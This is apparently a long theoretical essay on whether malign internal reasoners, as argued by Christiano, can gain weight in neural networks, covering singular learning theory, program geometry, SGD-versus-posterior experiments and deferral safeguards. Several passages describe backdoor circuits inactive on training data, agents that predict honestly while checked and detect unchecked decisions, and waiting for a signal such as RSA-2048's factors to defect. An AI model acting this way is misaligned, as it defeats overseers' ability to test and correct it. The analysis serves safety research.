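λ measures how changes in the weights affect loss on the training distribution. Suppose that a circuit, meaning a group of weights that together perform some operation, changes the network's output only when the input contains a certain phrase, and that the phrase never occurs in the training distribution. Changing those weights has no effect on the training loss, so they add nothing to λ. A network in which the circuit does something harmful when it sees the phrase has the same loss and the same λ as one in which it does nothing. This follows from the definition, though it has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes that a preference for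 simple solutions will remove hidden behaviour.

Only the prior distinguishes the two networks. Suppose the harmful behaviour requires 20 weights each to fall within a particular tenth of its range. A flat prior gives this a probability of 10⁻²⁰, equivalent to about 66 bits of program length. The posterior probability is still 10⁻²⁰ after a million or a trillion examples. If the same 20 weights affected every prediction, and the loss depended on each quadratically, they would add 10 to λ. The network would then be less probable than an equally accurate solution that did not need them, by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ after a million examples and 10⁹⁰ after a billion.

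Lau and colleagues show that the prior volume of a region enters the free energy as a constant, which can still be large. If the harmless network handles the phrase with the circuits it uses for ordinary text, and the harmful one needs 20 extra weights at particular values, the harmful one has a substantial disadvantage of 66 bits. But more training data won't increase this disadvantage if the data lacks the phrase. The error bound for networks described earlier also treats the disadvantage as a fixed number of bits, because the bound considers settings that agree on every possible input.

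In the limit of unlimited data, any input with a positive probability affects λ, however rare it is. But if a kind of input occurs once in a billion examples, there is only about a 0.1% chance that it appears among the first million. Until it does, the prior alone constrains the weights that matter only for that input.

The reasoning of Christiano's agents produces every prediction, so it is not an inactive circuit. In a network that worked this way, damaging the reasoning circuits would raise the loss, so their weights would add to λ. With a million examples, each extra weight on which the loss depends quadratically adds a penalty of about 10 bits. If an agent needed 1,000 more such weights than an equally accurate network without goals, its penalty would be about 10,000 bits larger, and the gap would grow with the logarithm of the number of examples.

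The content of the agent's goal could be an exception. An agent that predicts honestly throughout training because this is the best way to gain influence later might do so whatever it wanted the influence for. If changing the goal leaves every training prediction the same, the weights that represent the goal are free to vary and add nothing to λ. The log n term would then penalise the machinery that turns a goal into a prediction, but would not favour one such goal over another. It might not even favour a reasoner that values accuracy for its own sake over this agent, if both used the same machinery.

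Much the same is true of the ability to recognise an unchecked decision. A circuit that detects such decisions must not activate on the training examples, even if it processes all of them. Suppose its signal ranges from 0 to 1 and never exceeds 0.7 during training. Any threshold between 0.7 and 1 keeps the circuit inactive, so a flat prior over thresholds gives these values 30% of its probability, and this share does not shrink as n grows. Computing the signal accurately may require many weights to have particular values, but if nothing else uses the signal, those weights do not affect the training loss either.

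Of the four requirements, λ therefore bears mainly on the one about posterior weight.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Watanabe's theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, which the error bounds for Solomonoff induction and cut-off induction do not require. Urdshals and colleagues call this assumption a severe weakness for applications to language, where each word depends on those before it. They suggest treating each chunk of text as one independent example for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. They acknowledge that this does not cover later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or directly describe how well the model continues a long text from a prompt.

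*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) partly fills this gap with a similar theorem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. The theorem predicts that a Bayesian learner moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret as it gets more data. With enough data, the posterior would therefore favour a complex policy that obtains slightly more reward over a simpler one, just as it favours a complex predictor with slightly lower loss.

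The formula also describes behaviour as n becomes large, and its constant terms can matter a lot at any realistic n. Suppose two solutions each have 1,000 weights on which the loss depends quadratically, but the loss rises 100 times as steeply in each direction for one of them. The steeper solution's good region is ten times narrower in each of the 1,000 directions, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. λ does not reflect this difference. If the steeper solution also had some free directions, so that its λ was lower by 2, it would take 10⁵⁰⁰ examples for the posterior to give the two solutions equal weight.

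The odds of 10¹² therefore illustrate how the λ term behaves and are not a prediction about a real network. Murfet similarly warned Filan that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the behaviour the theory predicts, even in toy systems. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning programs from examples of their behaviour, suggests that these terms may be significant in that setting. This caution is relevant to internal reasoners, whose behaviour probably depends on many parts working together.

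The result also requires the loss to be analytic, which is a particular kind of smoothness. The one-unit network above doesn't meet this condition because max(0, a·x) has a kink at zero. Solutions that tie for the lowest loss must also make the same predictions on the training distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable a related set of conditions is for real data, where the network may be unable to represent the true source exactly.

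The formula describes the exact posterior, not the result of ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The definition of λ also does not by itself establish whether a low λ corresponds to a short program.

### Estimates in language models

Researchers estimate λ by making many small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues introduced a method that samples weights near the trained weights w*, with a probability density that falls exponentially at rate nβ as the loss increases. The estimate is nβ times the average amount by which the samples' loss exceeds the loss at w*.

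The two one-weight examples show why this works. If the excess loss is w², its average over the samples is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to the estimate, however far the algorithm moves it.

Mathematicians know the true λ for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched it for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true value for a large language model. In 2024 Murfet told Filan that researchers had basically no idea whether the estimates were accurate for language models, and that changes in an estimate were more trustworthy than its absolute value.

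Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the openly available Pythia family, and got values in the hundreds. If the data fixed every weight of the largest of these models, its λ would be about 3.4 billion. The researchers list these low values among the problems with current practice, along with the estimates' dependence on nβ.

One reason for caution is that the sampling algorithm was measuring a neighbourhood in which many parameter settings predict text much worse than the trained model does. They set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the samples' average loss was about 3.3 nats above the trained model's. When they tested how far they could compress the models, they allowed an increase of only 0.5 nats.

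They also compared λ with compressibility. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values, and recorded the fewest values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. Over a wide range of training checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ. This is some evidence that the estimates track a real property of the models. But both quantities rise during training, so a close fit is less surprising than it would be across unrelated models.

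*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the sampling problem in Pythia-1B. The standard method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Restricting the sampling enough to keep the predictions intact produced samples that reflected little except the prior. The researchers instead measured the geometry within a region where they had checked that the predictions barely changed.

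They divided the model into 144 components and studied how it completes strings of nested brackets at 154 checkpoints. They then removed each component's output and recorded how much the predictions changed. In the final model, removing components with higher estimated λ tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 when they used brackets in natural text.

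They also used a quadratic approximation to the loss to count the directions in which it rises steeply enough to matter at a given precision. If λ were a good description at that precision, the count should level off as the precision increases. Instead, it kept growing, roughly as the 0.6 power of the precision over a hundredfold range. At this scale, the complexity penalty would therefore grow faster than λ log n for any fixed λ. That makes it hard to apply one value of λ to a real language model, although the penalty still depends on how strongly the training data constrain the weights.

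None of these measurements can show whether a network has goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, reports that λ can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training loss. An unexpectedly high estimate might therefore suggest that one of two equally accurate models does more computation than the task needs. But Ji and colleagues point out that the geometry alone cannot identify the computation, which could be memorised text as easily as planning.

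A circuit that is inactive on the test data would not affect the estimate of λ, since random changes to its weights leave the loss the same. A circuit that responds to a particular phrase would affect the estimate if the data included that phrase, but researchers would need to know which phrase to include or sample it by chance.

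## Whether network weights rank programs as a universal machine does

The learning coefficient λ describes how much of weight space a solution occupies, but Christiano's argument measures simplicity by program length in bits. In the camera example, the simulated agents had a 41-bit advantage over the intended model. That advantage would carry over to a neural network only if the network's prior favoured short programs much as a universal machine's does. Two lines of research try to connect these kinds of simplicity. One makes programs continuous so that λ can be defined for them. The other compares the volume of weight space that a function fills with the length of a program that computes it.

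### Programs as points in a parameter space

Programs are normally discrete. Changing one bit gives a different program, with nothing in between, so there is no volume around a program to measure. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) deals with this by placing programs in a larger, continuous space.

The universal machine in this work stores a program as a table. Each row lists the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for one combination of current symbol and state. In the continuous version, each entry is a probability distribution over possible values. For example, an entry might be "right" with 99% probability and "left" with 1%. The machine draws a new value every time it consults an entry, so it may misread the table once and read it correctly the next time. Ordinary programs are the tables in which every entry is certain.

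The machine runs for a fixed number of steps, and the probability that it ends in the right state varies smoothly with the entries. A Bayesian learner given inputs and their correct outputs can therefore update over this space as it would over a network's weights, and every correct program has a λ.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Will Troiani relate this λ to how the program works. For each kind of misreading, they count the points in a run where a single misreading of that kind would make the answer wrong. These counts determine how the loss curves near the program. If a count is zero for every input, a small chance of that misreading does not affect the loss, at least to second order.

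Murfet and Troiani worked through the example of a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. Its table has six rows and 30 independent kinds of misreading. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30 kinds, a single misreading never changed the answer. Two combinations of the other six cancelled out, which left four directions in which the loss rises quadratically. The learner cannot use these cancellations because they would require a negative probability of error. If all 30 kinds had mattered independently, λ would have been 15. They did not calculate λ for this machine, and higher-order effects could add to it, but a count of table entries would overstate it.

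Short programs have a low λ in this space, because entries that a program never uses can take any value. In the comments on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Murfet explains that the length of the shortest program for a task therefore sets an upper limit on λ for that task. It does not set a lower limit, so a program can also have a low λ for reasons unrelated to its length.

### A preference for programs that survive errors

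One such reason is error correction. Suppose that d kinds of misreading can occur, and that a program still gives the right answer after any C of them. Murfet and Troiani prove that

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

If a program fails only when C + 1 misreadings occur, and each has a probability of about w, the probability of failure is about w^(C+1). The loss grows as the square of that probability, and a loss that depends on a higher power of w gives a lower λ. A program with 1,000 kinds of misreading that all matter independently has a λ of 500. If it still worked after any single misreading, its λ would be at most 250, and if it still worked after any two, at most 167. After a million examples, the complexity penalty is about 10,000 bits for the program that any misreading can break and at most about 5,000 bits for one that still works after a single misreading.

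A longer program can therefore rank above a shorter one. If the protection added 300 new kinds of misreading, and the program survived those too, its λ would still be at most 325.

A program cannot correct a mistake in the final step, when it writes its answer, because no step follows. Running a calculation three times and taking the majority helps only if the program correctly reads the instructions for counting the votes. Murfet and Troiani's current proof therefore covers a chosen set of misreadings and treats the rest of the table as reliable. Whether error correction lowers λ for the whole space is still open.

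The geometry also depends on the universal machine. A machine could recognise part of a program and look up the result instead of running it, and the geometry would then not reflect that part's structure. Program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar guarantee for the geometry.

### The cost of a long computation

The universal prior does not penalize running time, which is why Christiano's agents can evolve inside a short program. But running time does lower a program's prior probability if the machine can misread its table. Suppose a program consults an entry r times and any misreading makes the answer wrong. If each misreading has probability w, the chance of failure is about r·w, and the loss grows as r²w². This leaves λ unchanged, since λ depends only on the power of w. But w has to be r times smaller to keep the loss the same,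 which lowers the prior probability by log₂ r bits. For a billion consultations, that is 30 bits per entry, or 3,000 bits for a table with 100 such entries. This penalty follows from Murfet and Troiani's counts, though they do not work it out.

Error correction reduces the number of bits that long computations need. If the program checks its work at every step, so that it fails only if two misreadings occur in the same step, the chance of failure is about r·w². The entry then adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, and a billion consultations require 15 bits instead of 30.

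A program that simulates a civilisation must apply the same few rules an enormous number of times. With 10⁵⁰ consultations, each fragile entry would carry a penalty of 166 bits, more than the 128 bits Xu allows for the whole world. An intended model that simulated the physical universe would face similar penalties. Both would be penalised more than a model that used approximations and finished quickly. The effect on a reasoner that works directly on the prediction is less clear. It needs many steps, but it might also notice and repair its own mistakes, in which case a preference for error correction would help it.

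### The volume that matches on every input

Bushnaq's error bound allows a more direct comparison with program length, because it applies to ordinary network weights and measures everything in bits. It depends on V(w*, ε), the volume of weight settings that match the log-probabilities of a good setting w* to within ε on every possible input. The cost of w* is

C(w*, ε) = log₂ (V₀ / V(w*, ε)),

where V₀ is the total volume that the flat prior covers. After n data points,

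learner's total expected loss ≤ total expected loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + n·ε.

The bound holds for any tolerance, so one can choose the tolerance that gives the lowest total. Of the last two terms, one is the tolerance times the number of data points. Suppose the other is zero at a tolerance of one bit and rises by 100 bits each time the tolerance is halved. For a million data points, a tolerance of 1/1,000 makes each term about 1,000 bits, for a sum of about 2,000. A tolerance of one millionth also gives about 2,000 bits, nearly all from the term that rises as the tolerance shrinks. The best choice is about 1/7,000, which gives 1,420 bits.

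Unlike λ, C also reflects behaviour outside the training distribution, so it can differ between a network that lies about unchecked decisions and one that never lies. Agreement on every input is stricter than a low average training loss, so Bushnaq expects the penalty for it to be at least as large. Nobody knows how much larger it is in practice, or whether it follows a simple law like the one for λ as the tolerance shrinks.

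### From networks to programs

Bushnaq states two conjectures that would connect this quantity to program length. Both conjectures compare Bayesian networks with cut-off induction, a learner that runs every program below a fixed length and running time.

The first conjecture is that a universal machine can imitate a network with little overhead. Cut-off induction would then predict as well as any weight setting w*, apart from the overhead C(w*, ε), the tolerance and the number of bits needed to describe the architecture. The second conjecture is the reverse, that a Bayesian network would predict as well as any program, apart from the program's length and the overhead of building a universal machine out of the network's weights. If both were true, switching from programs to network weights would be much like switching from one programming language to another.

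Bushnaq guesses that something like the first is true, because a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a similar result for the full universal prior, which has no limit on running time. They constructed a program that uses random bits to choose a region of parameter space, with probabilities given by the prior over parameters. The program then generates data, one item at a time, from the model at the centre of the region. It uses more random bits to narrow the region as it generates data, so that the error in the log-probability of item t is at most 1/t².

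These errors add up to less than 1.65 nats, however many items there are. The program therefore gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since the program has a fixed length, the universal prior's total loss on any data exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most a constant. When Watanabe's assumptions also hold, the upper bound on the number of bits the universal prior needs to encode the data includes a λ log n term. The proof covers models that treat the items as independent given the parameters and that give every outcome at least some fixed positive probability.

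This is the less useful direction for Christiano's argument. It suggests that a hypothesis with very little weight in the universal prior cannot have much weight in a network whose architecture is easy to describe. Showing that malign hypotheses matter in networks requires a lower bound on their weight, which would take something like the second conjecture.

### From programs to networks

Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false for many architectures. The bound's definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and there is little reason to expect a flat prior over a polynomial's coefficients to resemble one over programs. An architecture's ability to approximate any function is not enough either, because histograms can do that too, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal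 Induction*.

A more promising condition is that the network can run programs. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, can do this within the limits of their memory, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps as text. Bushnaq at first assumed this would be enough, and outlined a proof in *Proof idea SLT to AIT*. Some of the transformer's layers would act as a universal machine, and the others would store a program for it to run. A shorter program needs less storage, so it leaves more weights free to take any value and takes up a larger volume of weight space. A flat prior over weights would then favour short programs, just as a flat prior over long bit strings does.

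The unused weights interfere with the computation because, under a flat prior, they can take any value in the allowed range, and many of those values would send unwanted signals to the rest of the network. Bushnaq gave unused storage neurons large negative biases, which keep them switched off unless their incoming weights are very large. The construction still needs many weights to store one bit of the program.

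In the bound that Bushnaq gave in the comments, the number of bits a network needs to implement a program is the program's length multiplied by the number of bits per weight and by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of values it passes from layer to layer). For a network with a width of 1,000, each bit of program would require thousands of bits. Bushnaq called the construction inefficient and thought that a better one might reduce the width factor to 1, but had no proof. The architecture may also need some further property besides the ability to run programs.

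### What a multiplier would change

Suppose the total multiplier were only 3. A malign program takes 960 bits, the intended model takes 1,000, and both predict equally well, so the malign program leads by 40 bits. In the network they would take 2,880 and 3,000 bits. The malign program would still lead, now by 120 bits, which raises the odds in its favor from about 10¹² to 1 to about 10³⁶ to 1.

This assumes the same multiplier for both. Bushnaq's construction gives only an upper limit on the number of bits a network needs to implement a program, because the network may be able to compute the same function more directly than by simulating a universal machine. If the malign program needs 3 bits per bit of length and the intended model only 2.5, the intended model leads by 380 bits.

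Fixed overheads can also change the order. Even without a multiplier, the two conjectures would allow a hypothesis to take more bits in the network than its program length, by up to the number of bits needed to build the universal machine there, or fewer, by up to the length of the architecture's description. If each of these limits were 1,000 bits, a hypothesis 40 bits shorter than another on the universal machine could be anywhere from 2,040 bits shorter to 1,960 bits longer in the network. The same problem arises between two universal machines, but translating programs into a transformer is probably harder than translating them into a second programming language.

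A multiplier above 1 would also favor programs that learn over programs that store what they need, because it applies to the bits that specify a program but not to the bits the program loses through poor predictions. In the earlier example from cut-off induction, a 100,000-bit program that lost 10 million bits while learning ended up just behind a 10-million-bit predictor written down directly. With a threefold multiplier, the direct version totals 30 million bits and the learning program 10.3 million. Any multiplier above about 1.01 puts the learning program ahead. This would help compact reasoners with goals, but also equally compact reasoners without them.

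### Whether description length is the right measure

In the comments on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Murfet objected that description length matters only when the set of hypotheses is countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Programs are countable, so each has its own prior weight, and a program's length adds a fixed number of bits to the learner's total loss. Network weights form a continuum, where the main penalty, λ log n, grows with the amount of data n, and the prior affects only terms that do not grow. Murfet therefore saw the central role of description length in Solomonoff induction as a by-product of using a countable set. Rounding the weights would make the set countable again, but the error bound would then hold for any prior, with no connection to program length unless someone built one in.

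Bushnaq replied that the architecture builds it in. If some of the weights implement a universal machine, a flat prior over the remaining weights acts as a prior over programs and favours short ones. The penalty for a program's length also does not become negligible as the weights get more precise, because the bound multiplies that length by the number of bits per weight. For weights of unlimited precision, Bushnaq expected the multiplier to be half of log n instead, where n is the number of examples. Even if the width factor fell to 1, a program 40 bits longer would then add about 400 bits to the bound after a million examples.

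The two largely agreed in the end that program length would set an upper limit on λ in such a network. They were less sure how far below the limit λ might be. Murfet expected error correction to lower λ, and Bushnaq was trying to use error correction to store programs more efficiently.

Real weights have limited precision, so whether they can be treated as continuous depends on the amount of data. If the loss depends quadratically on a weight, the 490 million examples in the earlier estimate for language models are enough to determine that weight to about 14 bits. Treating the weights as continuous is therefore reasonable if they have 16 bits each, but not if they have 4.

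Sterkenburg's doubt about linking networks to Solomonoff's prior applies to work by Mingard and colleagues. They sampled random weights for fully connected networks that compute functions of yes-or-no inputs, and saw a qualitative similarity between the networks' preference for simple functions and Solomonoff induction. Christiano's argument does not require the networks' prior to be the same as Solomonoff's, but it depends on the odds between two particular hypotheses, which a general preference for simplicity does not determine.

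### Weight norm and program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a precise link between program length and the size of a network's weights, rather than their volume. The network is a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, with more working memory at each pass, until it halts. Its weights can take only a fixed set of values. If these are −1, 0 and 1, the number of non-zero weights determines the weight norm (a measure of the weights' overall size). Musat shows that the smallest number of non-zero weights with which such a network can compute a function approaches K/log₂ K as the function's description length K grows.

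The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. In a network with N non-zero weights, specifying the position of each one takes about log₂ N bits, so the whole pattern can hold about N·log₂ N bits. Musat uses this capacity to store a program as a pattern of zeros and ones in a large matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, and the rest of the network runs the program.

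K/log₂ K rises with K, so in the long run functions with shorter programs need fewer non-zero weights. But the theorem is too coarse to show which of two functions needs fewer weights when their programs differ by only 40 bits. For a million-bit program, K/log₂ K is about 50,000 weights, and another 40 bits add only two. The theorem guarantees only that the relative error goes to zero as programs get longer, and a 1% error would be 500 weights. The error at this length may be much larger, since the layout in Musat's proof would use about 400,000 non-zero weights.

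The result also applies only to the best possible network. Many training methods include weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Musat proves that with the right amount of weight decay, the total description length of the best solution differs by only a small percentage from that of the solution the universal prior would make most probable. This does not show that training finds the best solution, or that a Bayesian average over all weight settings resembles one over programs.

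Musat's findings on the Bayesian question are mostly negative. Suppose the weights of ever larger networks are drawn independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, small weight norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. For example, if a network has a million weights and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being non-zero, the chance that it ever prints anything or halts is at most 1 in 5,000. Musat leaves open whether networks with a growing number of non-zero weights could still give a sensible prior over programs.

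### The reasoner's presence and its weight

Christiano's argument first requires that the learner can represent a predictor that uses a goal-directed reasoner to make its predictions. A network that can run a universal machine can represent any program that fits within its storage and running time, so a large enough looped transformer, or one that reasons in text, meets this requirement if any such reasoner fits within those limits.

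A network that produces its answer in a single pass is more like a circuit, where each step of a computation needs its own components. Bushnaq expects λ in such networks to be related to circuit size more than to program length. A 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps may have a low λ in a looped network, but a single-pass network could need something like a million components to run it, unless there is a shortcut. Christiano's agents get their weight in the universal prior because a short program can run a very long computation. Single-pass networks lack this feature, but they could still contain a reasoner that needs few steps.

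The second requirement, a posterior weight comparable to the intended model's, remains open. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland call for research on whether successful architectures have anything like a universal machine's bias before they see data. Even a proof that some do would probably involve a fixed overhead of far more than 40 bits. We therefore cannot use Xu's bit counts to determine whether a goal-directed reasoner or the intended model would have more weight in a network.

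These fixed overheads would be largely the same for two reasoners that differ only in their goals. The odds between them would then depend on how many bits each goal takes to specify in the network, which nobody has estimated.

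## Networks trained by gradient descent

In 2020 Christiano argued, without invoking other universes, that the problem with the universal prior would also arise when fitting neural networks to data. He started from the observation that a very broad prior is usually a poor one. A random program, like a random setting of a network's weights, reflects almost none of what a thoughtful person would assume before seeing any data. A reasoner could do better without knowing anything about its particular world. For instance, it could consider only hypotheses that explain why it exists and under which its choices matter, which rules out the overwhelming majority of programs.

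A broad learner will tend to predict the data indirectly, through a reasoner with a better prior, if the reasoner takes few bits to specify compared with the bits that its prior saves. Christiano expected the simplest good priors to be goal-directed, meaning that they would try to predict well. A more realistic example than Solomonoff induction is a learner that has to answer informal questions in ordinary language. Such a learner might end up containing an agent that reasons about how people use words.

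Christiano saw two dangers. The first is a treacherous turn by an agent whose goal happens to be easy to specify, since many different goals give an agent a reason to predict well while people are checking. The second is that the learned prior might work well for agents with simple goals but badly for the hard questions people care about, which would put AI systems that serve people at a disadvantage.

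Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice, but he thought there was a reasonable chance they would matter, and he considered them huge obstacles in theory. He favoured giving the learner a good prior from the start, so that no reasoner inside it could predictably do better, which makes the efficiency argument about cut-off induction a design goal. The prior would only have to be as good as the learner's computing power allowed.

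### From a posterior to a single trained network

Christiano's reasoning is about which hypotheses have the most weight, but ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which does not weigh hypotheses against each other. It starts from one random setting of the network's parameters and calculates how the loss on a small random batch of examples would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches.

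Where gradient descent ends up depends on how the loss slopes, as well as on the volume of each low-loss region. Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 10, and the loss is zero from 1 to 1.1 and from 9 to 10. With a flat prior, the posterior favours the wider region by 10 to 1. But if the loss slopes down towards the narrow region from everywhere else below 8, gradient descent from a random starting point ends there 80% of the time.

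Under some conditions, the randomness in training would remove this difference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes training with a constant step size, which first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the parameter values it visits approximate a posterior. This result covers only the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it does not predict which optimum training will find.

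*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers which local minimum training reaches. A true posterior sampler lands in each local minimum with probability proportional to its Bayesian evidence. Gradient descent would do the same if its noise had the right strength and were equal everywhere and in every direction. The noise in real training is usually uneven, so whether gradient descent matches the posterior sampler has to be tested empirically.

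### Comparing trained networks with posterior samples

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on small problems. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it classified them all correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated this list of answers, one of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists, as the function the network had learned.

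They repeated the training a million times, each time from new random weights. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior. They approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which matches the behaviour of random networks with infinitely wide layers.

Training and posterior sampling gave similar results. Trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and posterior samples 1.61%. The 913 lists that both methods produced accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A list's probability under one method was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. The researchers also found strong correlations between the two probabilities when they used other optimisers, convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and a network that classified film reviews.

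A factor of ten is only about 3 bits. If the hypotheses in Christiano's argument behaved the same way, ordinary training would leave a 40-bit gap in the posterior almost unchanged. But this experiment could not measure such a gap, because a million samples show little about probabilities far below one in a million (about 20 bits). In about 23,000 of the training runs, the network produced a list that never appeared among the posterior samples. The method also treats two networks as the same function if they agree on the 100 test images, even if they differ on other inputs.

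In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) looked for where trained networks stop resembling samples from the posterior. The resemblance holds for wide networks whose earlier layers stay close to their random starting values, so that they mostly learn to combine features they already had by chance. But a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, came within 1.4 percentage points of the posterior's overall accuracy while getting different images right. Posterior samples misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, and trained networks about 5% of the time.

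Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, in which training changes what the earlier layers compute. In one comparison, a digit-recognition network with fixed random features needed about 1,000 units in its final layer to fit the training data. When training could change every layer, 20 units were enough. An internal reasoner would presumably have to develop through feature learning, since random weights are very unlikely to contain one. The close match in wide networks is therefore weak evidence about whether training would produce one.

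Posterior samples can also predict much worse than trained networks. When Mingard gave a five-layer network very large random starting weights, single posterior samples misclassified 41% of the digits, while trained networks misclassified 9.8%. Averaging over the posterior would have reduced the error to about 10%, close to that of the trained networks, so most of the difference was noise in the individual samples. Mingard and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and others, who sampled posteriors for networks of finite width and found larger differences from ordinary training.

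It matters whether training averages over hypotheses or picks one. Suppose a malign hypothesis has 1% of the posterior. A Bayesian average gives its false predictions 1% of the weight every time. If training instead picked one hypothesis at random from the posterior, about one network in 100 would implement only the malign hypothesis, and the rest would not contain it at all.

### What small steps can reach

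A solution can have a large posterior weight even if no series of gradual improvements leads to it. Gradient descent can reach a solution only through intermediate networks, and each step has to lower the loss, at least on average. Consider a mechanism with 20 parts that improves predictions only when all of them are present. A network with 19 of the parts predicts no better than a network with none, so the loss does not slope toward building the first part.

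Christiano's civilisations are an extreme case of this, because half of a simulated universe is no use for prediction. Even if a network had enough running time to simulate a civilisation, training has no obvious path to such a simulation.

General reasoning is easier to reach because partial versions of it are useful. A network that plans one step ahead can do better than one that does not plan, and planning two steps ahead can be better still. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives a small example of an agent that learned in stages to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it learned to go straight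 to the cheese. Its regret fell from stage to stage while its estimated learning coefficient rose, which is the order the Bayesian theory predicts.

The middle stage also shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the agent would have had no reason to learn more than to go there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent learned to run to the right through a game level instead of collecting the coin that earned it a reward.

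Gradient descent can also remove agents. Some people who debate malign priors argue that it has powerful ways to eliminate misaligned circuits, and that an agent would find it very difficult to manipulate its own training. Their argument is convincing for circuits that raise the training loss, but not for circuits that are inactive on every training example.

Unlike the λ log n penalty, weight decay affects inactive circuits. If each training step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000, a weight that training does not otherwise change falls to about 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps, and to less than 0.01% after a million. But weight decay would not remove reasoning that an agent also uses for its honest predictions.

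### Keeping several models and deferring

In 2021 Cohen proposed a Bayesian learner with the kind of safeguard that Kosoy discussed. The learner keeps several of the most probable models, acts only when they agree, and otherwise asks a person. This protects the user as long as the intended model is among those it keeps.

A critic of this proposal argued that people would not train powerful systems this way. Bayesian learning takes so much computation that they would rather spend any computing budget on local search. Local search normally produces one model, so there would be no disagreement between models to notice. A defender replied that the two methods are not sharply divided, because any learner that does well with limited data must approximate Bayesian learning for some rich prior. If gradient descent finds roughly the most probable model, running it from several random starting points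 might find something like the few most probable models.

The critic expected those models to be too similar to check each other. Mingard's results for handwritten digits give this some support. One list of test answers, including one mistake, came up in about half of the training runs, so two separately trained networks would both give that list about a quarter of the time. Suppose each of ten networks has a 50% chance of being malign. All ten are malign about once in a thousand times if the chances are independent, but half the time if the networks always turn out alike, in which case their agreement is useless as a check. Elsewhere, a commenter suggested running copies of a learner in parallel to make manipulation harder, but exact copies given the same question would all make the same false prediction.

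The defender also suggested training a network to recognise when it should defer. It would practise on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior, where its mistakes would do no harm and an agent inside it could learn little about the real world. Deferring would earn a reward of 0, and making a prediction would earn

1 − (1 − δ) · maxᵢ [(pᵢ + ε) / (qᵢ + ε)],

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, qᵢ is its true probability, and δ and ε are constants between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.1 and ε is negligible, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A prediction that makes some outcome five times too likely loses 3.5. The network should then predict only if it thinks the chance of such an error is below about 3%. The defender did not think this exact rule was right, but expected something like it to work.

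The critic objected that rewarding a network for something does not guarantee the network will aim for it. An agent with a different goal could earn the same reward during training and pursue its own goal afterwards, if it could recognise when training had ended. The defender thought the agent could not recognise this, because the artificial environments and the real one would count as draws from the same prior. The critic doubted that a system could be competitive without real data such as text from the internet. Such text could reveal the year, or whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knew how to factor it. A model could wait to pursue its own goal until it saw the factors, which its trainers could not fake.

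A model that misbehaves at random is easier to catch. If it runs without failure in n artificial environments, each for as long as people intend to use it, its chance of failing in use is roughly 1/n or less. The critic accepted that this test might work for random failures, but not for failures that depend on a signal.

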